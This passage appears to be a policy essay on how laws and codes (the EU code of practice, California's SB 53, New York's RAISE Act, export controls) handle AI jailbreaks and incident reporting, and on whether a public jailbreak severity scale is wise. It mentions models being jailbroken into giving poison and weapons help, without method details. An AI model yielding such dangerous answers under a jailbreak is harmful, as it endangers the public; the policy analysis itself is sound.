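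Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. It requires them to assess four kinds of risk, including CBRN weapons, and to write a framework explaining how much risk they will accept and how they will stay within that limit. METR (2025) has published an example framework for an imaginary developer. If a model may have contributed to someone's death, the code requires the developer to send a first report within ten days.

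A jailbreak that hurts nobody isn't a serious incident under the Act. But under the code, developers should update their risk assessments when they learn something that materially undermines those assessments, as a universal jailbreak for biology surely would.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

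SB 53 sets a baseline by excluding information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by saying that a rival's chatbot gives it too. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's jailbreak scale and seems better for biology.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a safety incident.

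These state laws mostly concern harm that has already happened or a developer's loss of control over its model. They don't require a company to report somebody for asking about weapons. The ChatGPT user who got instructions for a poison and threatened to kill their parents would fall far below California's threshold of 50 victims. The Yemeni cell's rocket work isn't on SB 53's list of catastrophic risks, since a guided rocket isn't a CBRN weapon. No US federal law requires companies to report such users either. Congress could change this, as federal law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they find it.

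The government restricted Fable 5 using export controls, which weren't designed for jailbreaks. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The directive applied only to foreign nationals, although an American could have used the jailbreak just as easily. Anthropic took the model offline for everyone only because it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals.

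In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a replacement in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Under it, a government agency could seek fines, or in extreme cases limits on a model already in use, if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. To prevent abuse of this power, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court, with a faster procedure for emergencies.

Anthropic's proposal to Congress has some odd gaps, given how much the company worries about weapons. Its list of risks includes biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. A jailbreak doesn't count as a reportable incident until someone is harmed, so a company that found a universal jailbreak for biology would have no duty under that rule to tell anyone. Anthropic has promised to notify the government about significant jailbreaks anyway, which is a stronger commitment than the incident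 rule it wants Congress to pass.

### Should there be a fixed public standard?

The suspension of Fable 5 is the best argument for an agreed public scale of severity. With one, Amazon, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could at least have argued about the same four questions. A public scale also makes it harder for officials to treat a company they dislike more harshly than its rivals, and for a company to dismiss every jailbreak as minor. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* similarly argues for comparing safeguards across companies, because a developer that only compares its new model with its old one can't show that either is secure.

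Outsiders who report jailbreaks would also have a better idea of how urgently the developer ought to respond. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers need effective channels for receiving these reports.

The main argument against a fixed standard comes from experience with software flaws. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations relied for years on CVSS severity scores to decide what to repair first, although research found that this worked no better than choosing flaws at random. The scores measured how bad a flaw could be in theory, and left out whether anyone was exploiting it and what the affected computer was used for. The US cybersecurity agency has since dropped them as the basis for federal repair deadlines. A jailbreak score could have the same fault, because the same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls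 a laboratory than against a furniture shop's help desk.

Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a scale for scoring jailbreaks if AI companies maintain it for their own models, and wants an independent standards body to take it over. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* is also wary of Anthropic's ambitions, although it agrees that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor at most and criticises Washington's improvised response. For biology, a fully public scoring process would be dangerous, because attackers could learn what to ask for from a detailed explanation of why a jailbreak is critical.

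These are good reasons not to base the decision to keep a model online automatically on a score, but much weaker reasons to have no standard at all. A government could publish the criteria, name the people who apply them and set deadlines for a decision, while keeping the dangerous answers secret. It could also let assessors depart from the score if they explain why to a court or another independent body.

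CNAS recommends a standing process run by the National Security Agency and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before choosing a response, which could range from a small fix to closing public access. In June, such a process could have shown, before the government restricted Fable 5, whether GPT-5.5 found the same flaws.
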